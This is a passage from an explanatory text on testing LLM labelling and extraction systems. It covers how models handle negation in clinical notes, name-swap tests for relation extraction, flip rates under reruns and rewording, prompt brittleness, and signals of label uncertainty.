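A model can also make a mistake by accepting a denial in the text. One note contained "nega DM", short for "denies diabetes", but it also recorded long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, and a blood test result consistent with diabetes. DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral-8x7B answered that the patient had no diabetes, which counted as an error. The other three models answered "diabetes", and de Jesus and colleagues credit them with taking the rest of the note into account.

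However, a model that overlooked "nega" and reacted only to "DM" would have given the same answer. LLaMA 8B, one of the three, may well have done so. Its recall in cardiology averaged 0.96 and its balanced accuracy 0.76, so its specificity must have averaged 2 × 0.76 − 0.96 = 0.56, which means it marked about 44% of absent conditions as present. A tester could check by deleting the metformin and the blood test result from the note and leaving the denial. If the model still answers "diabetes", it isn't using the evidence.

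The results are also harder to interpret because each field allowed only "present" or "absent", and a condition that the notes never mentioned counted as absent. A model that recognized a denial would therefore get the same score as one that missed the condition. The researchers also merged each patient's notes from different visits and gave priority to "present" when the notes conflicted, so some apparent errors may reflect real changes over time.

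Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, tested more directly how models handle denials. They used 6,000 English-language radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan, whose software can alert doctors to words such as "fracture" and "tumor". Up to 40% of the words such systems highlight can be false alarms. The models had to remove every passage that ruled out a finding, and the researchers checked which of twelve alert words remained.

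In the table, recall is the share of ruled-out alert words that a model removed. Telegraphic forms are short notations such as "(–) Metastasis". The prompted models were given ten labelled examples, and the BERT models were trained on 4,200 reports.

| Model | F1 | Recall, full sentences | Recall, telegraphic forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.815 |
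| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.937 |
| BERT, trained on human labels | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.968 |
| BERT, trained on GPT-5.3's labels | 0.949 | 0.990 | 0.661 |

GPT-5.3 handled both forms well. Gemma 4 missed about 31 of the 169 telegraphic cases, and the BERT model trained on GPT-5.3's labels missed about 57. These misses barely affected their overall scores because telegraphic forms made up only 15% of the ruled-out words. Phrases like "no evidence of" are surface cues for a denial, and a model that has learned to rely on them can fail when a minus sign marks the denial instead.

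The study provides little evidence about diagnoses under consideration, since its test set contained only nine alert words that appeared in speculative passages and should have been removed. But its codebook shows how much the right answer depends on the purpose. "R/O pneumonia" (rule out pneumonia) keeps its alert, because the radiologist suspects pneumonia. If a scan shows no sign of a stroke and the radiologist suggests another scan "to exclude" one, the alert is removed. In the Brazilian study, recording a condition that was only part of a differential diagnosis was an error. One system would therefore probably keep Mrs Hale's possible anaemia and the other would leave it out, and both results could be correct.

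Some denials are ambiguous. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026) extracted symptoms and vaccinations from notes written in Japanese primary-care clinics. Their best model, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B, reached an average F1 of 0.906 over nine categories of information, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.875 with a few examples in the prompt. Many of the remaining errors were in lists that end with a single negation, such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative." The patient may have neither symptom, or may have diarrhoea without nausea.

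Yoshihara and colleagues think that even experts would struggle to agree on such notes, which makes them boundary cases rather than lookalikes. They don't report how many of the errors were of this kind. A single physician labelled 70% of the test notes, so the answer key for some of these cases may be one person's guess. As with disputed contrast pairs, a tester should keep such notes out of the main score. In the clinic, "unclear" would be more useful than a confident yes or no.

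### Names as cues

A relation extraction system identifies how two things in a text are related, for example whether a person founded a company or works for it. In "Steve Jobs founded Apple in a garage", the two names alone suggest the answer. A system that relied on the names would also answer "founder" for "Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985".

He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, cite an earlier finding that the names alone are enough to predict the correct relation in over half of the examples in TACRED, a widely used dataset. As with the hypothesis-only classifiers, this doesn't show that a system relies on the shortcut. An entity-replacement test can show whether it does:

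1. Take a text from which the system extracts a relation correctly.
2. Replace each name with another name of the same type, everywhere it occurs.
3. Check that the new text still states the relation and reads naturally.
4. Run the system again. The correct relation is still the same, so a missing or different answer is an error.

The replacement has to be of the same type as the original because a system can legitimately use types as evidence. For example, a person can found a company but can't be its subsidiary. The new statement can be false, as in "Angela Merkel founded Toyota in a garage", because the system's task is to report what the text states.

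In practice, systems often extract facts from whole documents, where one name can occur many times and take part in several relations. Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals*, built a program that replaces names in Wikipedia articles. It first merges entries that share a name into one entity. It then searches other documents for a replacement of the same type that takes part in similar relations and appears among similar words, comparing up to 16 words on each side. It rejects names that are too similar to the original, such as "U.S." for "United States", which would leave the meaning unchanged. It repeats this with other names until at least 70% of the document's relations involve a replaced name.

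In one example, an article about Eminem's album *The Eminem Show* becomes an article about an album called *London Calling* by Marilyn Manson. The model had correctly identified the song "Cleanin' Out My Closet" as part of the original album. After the names were replaced, it failed to link the corresponding song to the new album, although the sentence was otherwise the same.

Modarressi and colleagues tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa model that had an F1 of 78.0 on the original documents. After the replacement, the model still found 68.6% of the relations it had extracted correctly from those documents. They call this measure pairwise consistency. It differs from the pair consistency used for contrast pairs because it leaves out every relation that the model missed in the original.

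They interpret the lost 31.4% as relations that the model had extracted by relying on the names or on prior knowledge. Some of the loss probably comes from faulty replacements, since a human check found 5 of 50 replaced relations implausible. But models trained partly on documents with replaced names scored 88.3% on the same measure, so the edited documents contained enough information to extract most of the relations.

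He and colleagues built a benchmark for single sentences called DREB. They took the test sentences of TACRED and two revised versions of it, and drew replacement names of the same type from Wikidata, a public database. Two filters then chose among the candidates. The first is a small network that sees only the two names and predicts the relation, and the program prefers names that give this network little to go on. The second uses the language model GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of each new sentence:

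log PPL = −(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here *n* is the number of words, and P is the probability that GPT-2 gives each word after reading the ones before it. If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Awkward sentences tend to have a higher perplexity, so the program keeps the candidate with the lowest. The mix of relations doesn't change, so a model can't improve its score by guessing "no relation" more or less often than before.

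The table gives the F1 of two fine-tuned models on the original sentences and then on DREB.

| Model | TACRED | TACREV | Re-TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 70.8 → 44.4 | 80.2 → 50.6 | 88.9 → 39.4 |
| IRE | 71.3 → 50.9 | 79.4 → 57.2 | 87.4 → 46.3 |

The scores fell by 20 to 50 points. Both models did best on the original version of Re-TACRED and worst on its edited version, so a high score on the ordinary test didn't show that a model was using the meaning of the sentence. IRE scored 82.2 on the edited Re-TACRED sentences after training designed to reduce its reliance on names, so the task was still possible.

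These drops probably overstate the effect of randomly changing names, because DREB deliberately chooses names that don't suggest the relation. The checks on the new sentences were also automatic, and a sentence can have low perplexity without clearly stating the original relation.

Neither experiment tested a prompted language model. Research cited by He and colleagues found that large language models rely too heavily on what they have learned about names. But in Windisch's study of cancer trials, misleading identifiers had little effect on three commercial models. A buyer should therefore run the replacement test on the system being considered rather than assume a 30-point drop or no drop.

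Relying on names does the most damage when the facts are new. If a company appoints a new director, the old director's name is still more strongly associated with the company, so a system that relies on this association will miss the appointment.

### Errors with other causes

Extraction systems also make errors that have little to do with names or denials. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) examines the errors of two fine-tuned models that label names in news reports as persons, organisations, locations or miscellaneous. LLaMA-3.1-8B writes out the sentence with the labels inserted, while BERT-MRC, an older system, selects spans from the text. Their F1 scores were close (93.9 and 93.0), but their errors differed. The table gives each kind of error as a share of the model's errors; wrong boundaries make up the remainder.

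| Error | LLaMA-3.1-8B | BERT-MRC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| Label on text that should have none | 25.2% | 11.1% |
| Missed name | 13.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong boundaries | 22.9% | 14.4% |

BERT-MRC mostly missed names, while LLaMA mostly found them but gave them the wrong type. In a report about "Permian cash prices", for instance, LLaMA labelled "Permian" as a location, although the dataset's guidelines put adjectives derived from place names under "miscellaneous". Zhan and colleagues attribute such errors to a conflict between the guidelines and what the model learned before fine-tuning. Similarly, the models tested with reassigned definitions often kept to a label's familiar meaning.

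Some of the extra labels may not be errors. In a sentence about playing for New South Wales "in the Super 12", LLaMA labelled "Super 12" as miscellaneous, but the answer key left it unlabelled. Super 12 was a rugby competition, so the model's answer is defensible.

Zhan and colleagues also report evidence against memorisation. When they replaced the label names with the letters A to D and fine-tuned the models, average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, so the models didn't need the words "person" or "location". But the names in the sentences stayed the same, so this test can't show whether the word "Permian" triggers the location label. An entity-replacement test would be more informative.

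In a small biomedical sample, most false positives came from reading too much into the text. Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, had language models assign concepts from a standard medical list to passages, then looked at 104 apparent false positives from 20 passages. The text supported 18 of them, which the human annotators had missed. The other 86 were real errors:

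| Cause | Number | Share of all 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-generalising from the context | 31 | 29.8% |
| Inferring more than the passage supports | 28 | 26.9% |
| Lexical triggering | 11 | 10.6% |
| Concept too broad or too narrow | 11 | 10.6% |
| Shift in meaning | 5 | 4.8% |

Lexical triggering, where a word in the passage apparently suggests a concept the passage doesn't express, is the error category closest to a surface cue. It accounts for 11 of the 86 real errors (13%), while the two kinds of over-interpretation together account for 69%. The exact shares are very uncertain with so few passages, but over-interpretation was clearly more common in this sample.

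The design encourages this result, because Liu and colleagues wanted to find concepts that a passage only implies and asked the models to consider what a reader could plausibly infer. A system that had to record only explicit statements would probably over-interpret less. The categories also overlap somewhat, because the models often turned a partial cue in the text into a broader claim.

On the Brazilian notes, models made the opposite error and inferred too little. Some missed diabetes when a note mentioned regular metformin use but never named the disease. In another case, three of the five models missed high blood pressure even though the note gave both its full name and its abbreviation, and the prompt listed the term. Reliance on the condition's name can't explain that error, since the note included the name.

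Surface cues therefore explain part of extraction error. They matter a great deal for relations between well-known names and for denials written in unusual notation, but less when the system has to decide how much to infer. In those cases, rewriting the codebook may help more than removing a cue.

### A test set with five versions of each fact

A practitioner can test an extraction system by writing five versions of a fact that it should find. Suppose a clinic wants to extract Mrs Hale's drug reactions. Penicillin is a good drug to test with because it is well known for causing rashes, so a system that relies on names will tend to report one.

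| Version | Text | Correct record for Mrs Hale |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | "Penicillin gave Mrs Hale a rash." | Rash from penicillin |
| Denied | "Penicillin did not give Mrs Hale a rash." | No rash from penicillin |
| Hypothetical | "If penicillin gives Mrs Hale a rash, stop the treatment." | Nothing established |
| Someone else | "Penicillin gave Mrs Hale's son a rash." | Nothing about her |
| Name-swapped | "Paracetamol gave Mrs Hale a rash." | Rash from paracetamol |

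A system that responds to the words "penicillin" and "rash" will record a reaction for Mrs Hale in each of the first four versions, and three of those records will be wrong. If it misses the paracetamol rash, it probably relied on the association between penicillin and rashes. The tester should try several replacement drugs, because a single one may have its own associations.

The results should include a separate score for each of the five versions, as well as the share of facts for which the system gets all five right. The average over all texts can mislead because, if the field allows only "reaction" and "no reaction", a system that never records a reaction still gets three of the five versions right, or 60%. Separate values for "denied" and "not established" make it harder for such a system to score well, and show whether a system recognized the denial or just missed the sentence.

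Short, tidy sentences are easier to process than real notes, so the tester should insert the five versions into complete notes and vary the wording. Some denials should use "no evidence of", and others a minus sign or a "No" after a colon. The hypothetical versions should include "rule out" and "consider" as well as "if", and the tester should take their correct answers from the codebook. Name swaps also have to change abbreviations and later mentions.

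The shop can use the same method to test a system that extracts delivery dates. It can start from "My parcel came on Thursday" and add "My parcel didn't come on Thursday", "If it comes on Thursday, I'll be away" and "My neighbour's parcel came on Thursday". For the fifth version, it can take a message that names a well-known carrier and substitute an obscure one. Fifty facts make 250 texts, but as with contrast pairs, the margin of error depends on the number of facts rather than the number of texts. If the system gets all five versions right for 80% of the facts, the margin is about 11 percentage points in either direction.

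## Checking whether the same text always gets the same label

The tests so far have mostly relied on a single run of the classifier. Before the shop relies heavily on any one label, it should find out whether the classifier would give that label again. Four checks test this, and none of them changes a message's correct label.

| Check | What changes | What stays the same | What a changed label means |
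|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | Nothing | Mail, instructions, model and settings | Chance, or an unannounced model update, affected the label |
| Reworded text | The wording of the mail | Its meaning and the instructions | The sorter reacts to wording, or the edit changed the meaning after all |
| Reworded instructions | The wording, order or layout of the prompt | The mail and the content of the codebook | The label depends on how the shop asks |
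| Irrelevant context | Added text with no bearing on the label, such as a legal notice | The mail and the instructions | Surrounding material affects the label |

The repeated run should come first, because labels that change by chance will also change in the other three checks.

### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes when the prompt is run again or the text is edited without changing its correct label. Suppose the shop runs the same prompt twice on 1,000 mails. The sorter marks 120 as complaints each time, but 15 of the first 120 lose the label in the second run and 15 other mails gain it. The flip rate is only 3% (30 of 1,000), but one in eight of the mails first marked as complaints lost that label.

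The shop then rewords its instructions, and 80 labels differ from the first run, a flip rate of 8%. About 3 points of that would probably have occurred without any rewording, so only the remaining 5 points or so are evidence that the instructions' wording matters.

A flip rate also depends on how many versions the tester tries. If each rewording of an email has an independent 10% chance of changing its label, five rewordings have a 41% chance of changing it at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). Two flip rates are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same number of versions per text.

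### How accuracy hides flips

Suppose two prompts are each right on 90% of a set of texts with two possible labels. When both are wrong about a text, they must have given it the same wrong label, so they disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong. If *s* is the share of texts that both get wrong, then

disagreement = 0.10 + 0.10 − 2s

Both prompts are 90% accurate in all three of the following cases. If they make exactly the same errors, *s* is 0.10 and they never disagree. If they share no errors, *s* is 0 and they disagree on 20% of the texts. If their errors are independent, *s* is 0.01 and they disagree on 18%.

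The same reasoning gives the shop a way to detect errors without an answer key. If a text has one correct label and two runs give it different ones, at least one run is wrong. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least the flip rate. A flip rate of 8% means that the runs are wrong on at least 4% of mails on average. (This doesn't hold for boundary cases with several defensible labels.)

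When He and colleagues reversed the order of their codebook entries, about a fifth of the labels changed, but average accuracy moved by less than one point.

### Running the same prompt again

Developers can usually set a model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. The program divides the score of each possible next token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature gives the top token nearly all the probability. At a temperature of zero, the program picks the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer in practice, though in theory it should.

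The same text can get different labels because of rounding, as Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) explain in *Much Ado about Prompting*. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model performs a huge number of additions, and their order can vary.

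These differences are tiny, so they matter only when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. A sorter will keep returning "complaint" if that label scores far above the others, but it may switch if another label scores almost as high. If the model writes out its reasoning first, one different word early on can also change the rest of the explanation.

Çelebi and Penczynski cite earlier studies in which 2% to 12% of labels changed between runs, depending on the model and the task. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, found fewer changes. When a labelling task was repeated at temperature zero after several months, 2.8% of labels changed for GPT-4o, 1.0% for Claude Opus and 0.6% for Llama 3.1. Some of the earlier studies ran each prompt 30 to 50 times, which gives a label many more chances to change.

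A fourth model in Rhodes's test, Claude Sonnet, did not reproduce its labels, because its provider had upgraded it between runs. The shop should therefore record the exact model version and repeat the check after every update.

### Rewording the text

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on question answering, so their results apply to labelling only by analogy. They had Llama 3.3 edit the questions in two ways, either replacing words with synonyms or keeping the words but changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. They ran all the models at temperature zero.

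On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. On SQuAD, where the answer is a passage in a given text, the F1 score fell by 3.38 and 2.72 points respectively. These are net changes, so they show only the minimum instability. A 7.72-point drop in accuracy means that at least 7.72% of answers went from right to wrong, and more did if any went from wrong to right.

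However, some of the synonyms changed more than the wording. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong answer "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original answers are names of theories, so a psychology student who knew the material might well hesitate over the new versions.

The results for different model sizes fit this explanation. On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss), perhaps because they knew more of the technical terms that the edits removed. On SQuAD, where the edits had to leave the answer unchanged, larger models tended to lose less. The 7.72 points therefore probably overstate how much models depend on wording when the meaning stays the same.

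The shop can avoid this problem by having someone label each reworded mail without seeing the original, as with the contrast pairs. If that person's label differs from the original's, the edit is at fault.

### Rewording or reformatting the instructions

Çelebi and Penczynski tested different instructions on a real labelling task, using three codebooks from economics experiments. One codebook is used to decide whether a chat message contains a promise, and the other two to rate how many steps ahead a player is thinking. They turned each codebook into two prompts, a short one with one-line descriptions and a full one with the original definitions and background. They then varied the layout (headings, bullet points or plain prose) and the framing (a sentence describing the task and another assigning the model a role such as "behavioral economist").

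The table gives the number of comparisons in which accuracy rose or fell significantly (p < 0.001). For each model and prompt length, there were 12 comparisons of layout and 9 of framing.

| Model | Layout, short prompt | Layout, full prompt | Framing, short prompt | Framing, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
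| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

With full codebooks, layout made almost no difference to accuracy. GPT 5.4's three framing effects came from the sentence describing the task, which added a little information by naming the kind of game the players were in. With short prompts, changes were more common but had no consistent direction. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that researchers should spend their time on a codebook's content rather than its presentation. Their results support this, since the full instructions raised GPT 5.4's accuracy on one strategy task from 47.4% to 81.3%.

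The results are weaker evidence that individual labels stay the same. Çelebi and Penczynski used McNemar's test, which depends only on the texts that exactly one of two prompts gets right. If *b* texts are right only under the first prompt and *c* only under the second, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels change, with 100 going from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. The statistic is 0, although the flip rate is 20%. Even a split of 120 to 80, which lowers accuracy by 4 points, gives a statistic of only 8, below the roughly 10.8 required for significance at the 0.1% level.

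The choice of texts also makes stable labels more likely. Çelebi and Penczynski used only messages that both human annotators had labelled the same way, which removes many of the boundary cases. They also used unusually thorough codebooks, and warn that prompt design may matter more with the sparser codebooks common elsewhere in the social sciences.

### Do people react to the same changes?

Prompt brittleness is sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested whether people are brittle too by making the same changes to the instructions for five open models and for paid annotators. The tasks were rating how offensive a comment is and naming the emotion in a text. For each version of the instructions, each model labelled each text 100 times and ten people labelled it. No annotator saw more than one version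 of the same task.

They used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the distribution of labels under each version with the distribution under the original instructions. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The table shows some of the results for offensiveness, averaged across models.

| Change to the instructions | Five models | People |
|---|---|---|
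| Different conjunction in the list of labels | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Typing error in a label | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Scale with a different number of steps | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The figures for people look high even for a trivial change of conjunction. Li and colleagues think this is because they had only ten human answers per text, and two small groups will differ by chance. The useful comparison is therefore within each column. The models' figure rises from 0.06 to 0.27 when the labels are in reverse order, while the figure for people barely changes. In the emotion task, replacing the label names with synonyms clearly affected both people and models.

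Li and colleagues conclude that new label sets and formats affect people and models alike, but that typing errors and reversed label order affect models more. A separate statistical test found that these last two changes also affected people. Reversing the labels shifted their ratings of offensiveness, and a typing error in a label shifted their choice of emotions. The offensiveness result could be due to chance, since it only just passed the 5% level and they ran nine such tests per task.

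Changing the scale also differs from adding a typing error, because it changes the question. If the shop replaces "complaint" and "other" with five levels of dissatisfaction, people have good reason to answer differently. They have no such reason when "other" is simply listed before "complaint", so label order is the better test of a sorter. The models in this study are fairly old and mostly small, and the largest, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, was generally the steadiest.

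### Adding irrelevant text

Customer emails often include quoted threads, advertisements and confidentiality notices. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured the effect of irrelevant text by placing about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before exam questions. They tested eight models, mostly with reasoning switched off. Each model answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different blocks of made-up words.

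For each question, they calculated the change in the share of correct answers. They averaged these changes to get the net change in accuracy, and averaged their sizes, ignoring the sign, to get what they call instability. If one question goes from 90% correct to 70% and another from 50% to 70%, the net change is 0 and the instability is 20 points. They also report the average drop among the tenth of questions with the largest drops.

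Some questions will always seem to get worse by chance, especially when you pick out the worst tenth afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using only answers given without the extra text, and subtracted the result from both the measured instability and the measured drop. The table shows the corrected figures for six of the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy is in percent and the other columns are in percentage points.

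| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Net change | Instability | Drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, but on the worst-affected tenth of questions its share of correct answers fell by almost 20 points. Across all four sets of questions, the highest instability was 13.6 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and the largest drop in the worst tenth was 53.2 points (Mistral Large 3). These figures describe changes in how often a model is right. The flip rate, which is the share of individual answers that change, could be quite different.

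The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00, so a list of mails that confuse one sorter is little help in predicting which will confuse its replacement.

Çelebi and Penczynski also added irrelevant text, but to the instructions, and found no significant effect on GPT 5.4's accuracy. The two results are compatible, because McNemar's test detects net changes in accuracy and would miss most of the changes in both directions that Zhang and colleagues measured. A labelling task with a detailed codebook may also be more stable than a hard exam question.

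A real mail is unlikely to contain ten thousand tokens of nonsense, but even ten tokens had some effect. Ordinary web pages also affected GPT-5.4. That model was least stable when it had already answered 20 other questions from the same exam in the same conversation. This is a good reason for the shop to start a fresh prompt for each mail instead of labelling a batch in one conversation.

When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop in the worst tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. More reasoning did not always help further, and some questions still got much worse.

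### Clear cases and contested ones

A model may label most texts consistently and a few erratically, which an average flip rate may not show. Rhodes studied this by having four models label each of 832 criteria "decidable", if a fixed check could settle it, or "judgment", if someone would have to interpret it. For example, a rule to keep logs for 24 months is decidable, while a rule that a disclosure must be adequate needs judgment.

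Pairs of models agreed almost perfectly on criteria chosen to be clear (Cohen's kappa of 0.92 to 0.99), but much less on 231 criteria from the EU's AI Act and guidance from a US financial regulator (0.20 to 0.50).

Rhodes then checked whether each model's labels stayed the same when the wording changed. In one test, a language model paraphrased the criteria. In the other, a program put neutral phrases around them, so no paraphrase could alter the meaning. The table gives flip rates for contested criteria, on which the four models had disagreed, and for clear ones, on which they had all agreed.

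| Model | Paraphrase, contested | Paraphrase, clear | Neutral phrases, contested | Neutral phrases, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

Opus flipped labels far more often on contested criteria in both tests, and GPT-4o did so in the one with neutral phrases. These rates are much higher than the 1% to 3% of labels that changed when Rhodes reran the same prompt, so chance alone can't explain them.

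Rhodes argues that this pattern is a fault rather than a proper response to hard cases. If the models were being suitably cautious, he reasons, they would hedge, show no bias in one direction, do somewhat worse everywhere, and give reworded text the same label. Parts of this argument are weak.

The instructions forbade hedging, so a model that leaned 55 to 45 towards "decidable" had to give the same one-word answer as a model that was certain. We therefore can't tell from the lack of hedging how sure the models were. Real ambiguity should make results worse on the ambiguous criteria but not on the clear ones, which is roughly what happened.

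The disagreement between models is also more systematic than you would expect from the low kappa. GPT-4o labeled 41 of the 231 regulatory criteria decidable, and Llama labeled 145, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. This is close to the result we would get if both models ranked the criteria in the same order but Llama had a lower threshold for labeling one decidable.

The evidence from a second set of rules, written for an AI agent that handles credit, supports Rhodes better. There, GPT-4o was more lenient than Llama, so it was not simply a strict reader. It called 71% of the criteria that needed judgment decidable, compared with 1% in the regulatory texts. Rhodes suggests that the agent rules look mechanical because they name data fields such as `customer_consent_logged`. If so, the models were responding to a surface cue. (The agent rules included only 24 criteria that needed judgment, so the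 71% is a rough figure.)

The label flips under rewording are the strongest part of the argument, though the pattern doesn't hold for every model. When the program added neutral phrases, Llama was less stable on the clear criteria than on the contested ones, and Sonnet showed little difference between the two. But for Opus and GPT-4o, the flips are a fault even if both labels were defensible, because a neutral phrase gives no reason to change the label, and a careful reader who found a rule hard could still apply it the same way both times.

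Rhodes's results don't show that these criteria should have been easy for the models. Testing that would require letting the models answer "unclear" and giving the same reworded criteria to several people. The shop should report flip rates separately for clear mails and for boundary cases like the Thursday mail, because a 3% average could mean that a few clear mails flip or that nearly every boundary case does.

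### Consistent and wrong

A low flip rate is necessary for a good sorter but doesn't show that its labels are right. A sorter that only looks for the word "complain" gets the "can't complain" mail wrong every time, yet its label stays the same across runs and when the instructions change. Adding a confidentiality notice can change the label only if the notice contains the word.

Rewording the text can expose this sorter, but only if the new version leaves out the word. No rewording would expose a sorter that labels all mail "other", so the shop needs contrast pairs as well.

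Rhodes found examples of consistent errors. On the credit agent's rules, all four models agreed that 41 criteria were decidable, but 7 of those labels were wrong according to the answer key. In another experiment, after he gave the models more detailed instructions with worked examples, they agreed on 71 regulatory criteria that they had previously disputed. Only 57.7% of the new unanimous labels were correct, while answering "decidable" every time would have scored 74.6% on the same criteria. Another language model produced the answer key for the regulatory criteria, so these percentages are approximate, but the models' agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

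## Measuring uncertainty near the boundary

A label can be uncertain for two reasons. The email may be open to more than one label, so that informed people disagree about it, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. Or it may be clear to informed people while the model lacks the knowledge to understand it, which they call epistemic uncertainty. A stronger model or better examples can resolve epistemic uncertainty, but not aleatoric uncertainty, because the email has no single right label.

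*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) treats ambiguous input as a separate source of uncertainty, because the person who wrote it can often clarify it. If a customer writes "Where is my parcel?", the shop can ask when they ordered it. The customer who wrote the Thursday mail has already explained everything, so only the codebook's rule on dismissed delays can settle its label.

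### Several readers for each mail

Suppose ten employees label three mails using only the shop's original one-sentence definition of a complaint. "RTS" is a carrier's abbreviation for "return to sender", and all the employees know it. (The numbers are invented.)

| Mail | Readers who chose "complaint" | Majority label | Sorter's probability of "complaint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My parcel never arrived." | 10 of 10 | complaint | 0.97 |
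| "Tracking says RTS again." | 10 of 10 | complaint | 0.55 |
| The Thursday mail | 6 of 10 | complaint | 0.58 |

With one "gold" label per mail, the answer key would label all three mails "complaint", and the sorter would get full marks. The sorter's probabilities show that the last two mails differ from the first, but not why. Only the readers' votes show that the Thursday mail is itself ambiguous, while the doubt about "RTS" comes from the model.

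Small panels give only a rough measure of how much readers agree. If 90% of readers would call a mail a complaint, a panel of five will split three to two, in one direction or the other, about 8% of the time. If readers in general are evenly divided, a panel of five will be unanimous about 6% of the time. A split can also come from carelessness, so it helps to ask the readers for their reasons.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models recognise how urgently someone needs medical care. It has four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and go to the emergency department now. Twenty emergency physicians rated 667 cases, with five physicians per case, and could choose two adjacent levels if both were reasonable. Another 247 cases kept their labels from earlier datasets.

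Linzmayer and colleagues separated clear cases from ambiguous ones by calculating a distance between the ratings of each pair of physicians. The distance is the square of the number of levels between the two ratings, or zero if the ratings share a level. A case counts as ambiguous if the average distance over all pairs exceeds 0.75, which was true of 217 cases.

This is a demanding standard for ambiguity. If three physicians choose "24 to 48 hours" and two choose "within weeks", six of the ten pairs differ by one level, so the average difference is 0.6 levels. The case therefore counts as consensus, with "24 to 48 hours" as its single correct answer. A model that answers "within weeks" is marked wrong, although two of the five physicians chose the same answer. Some of the errors the benchmark records on clear cases may be of this kind.

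### Four signals of doubt

The shop can't put every mail in front of ten people, so it needs signals from the sorter itself.

**Label probabilities** come from the model's output, normalised over the permitted labels. The gap between the top two is a measure of how close a text is to the line where the model's answer changes. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, define this closeness as

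Φ = (log P₁ − log P₂)²

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the two likeliest outputs. On the line itself, Φ is 0. With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 it is 1.21, and with 0.55 and 0.45 it is only 0.04. When a model writes whole sentences, there are far too many possible outputs to compare, so Liang and colleagues estimate Φ from a limited number of samples. The line in question is the model's own boundary, which may be in a different place from the codebook's.

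Normalised probabilities also depend on the list of labels. In *JevCascade*, Li and Chen (2026) studied models that score every label on a list in one pass without writing any text. They shortened the list and rescaled the remaining labels' probabilities to predict the models' accuracy on the shorter list. Predictions based on which label ranked first were off by 1.33 percentage points on average, while those based on the rescaled probabilities were off by 21.0 points because the probabilities were too high. If the shop drops a label, it can't assume that a probability of 0.75 still corresponds to the same accuracy.

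**Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. This method works with any commercial service, but the number is just more generated text. In the tests by Casanova and colleagues, it barely changed when the definition in the prompt was wrong. It can also be too coarse to be useful. If a sorter only answers 85, 90 or 95, the shop has just three groups of mail to choose between.

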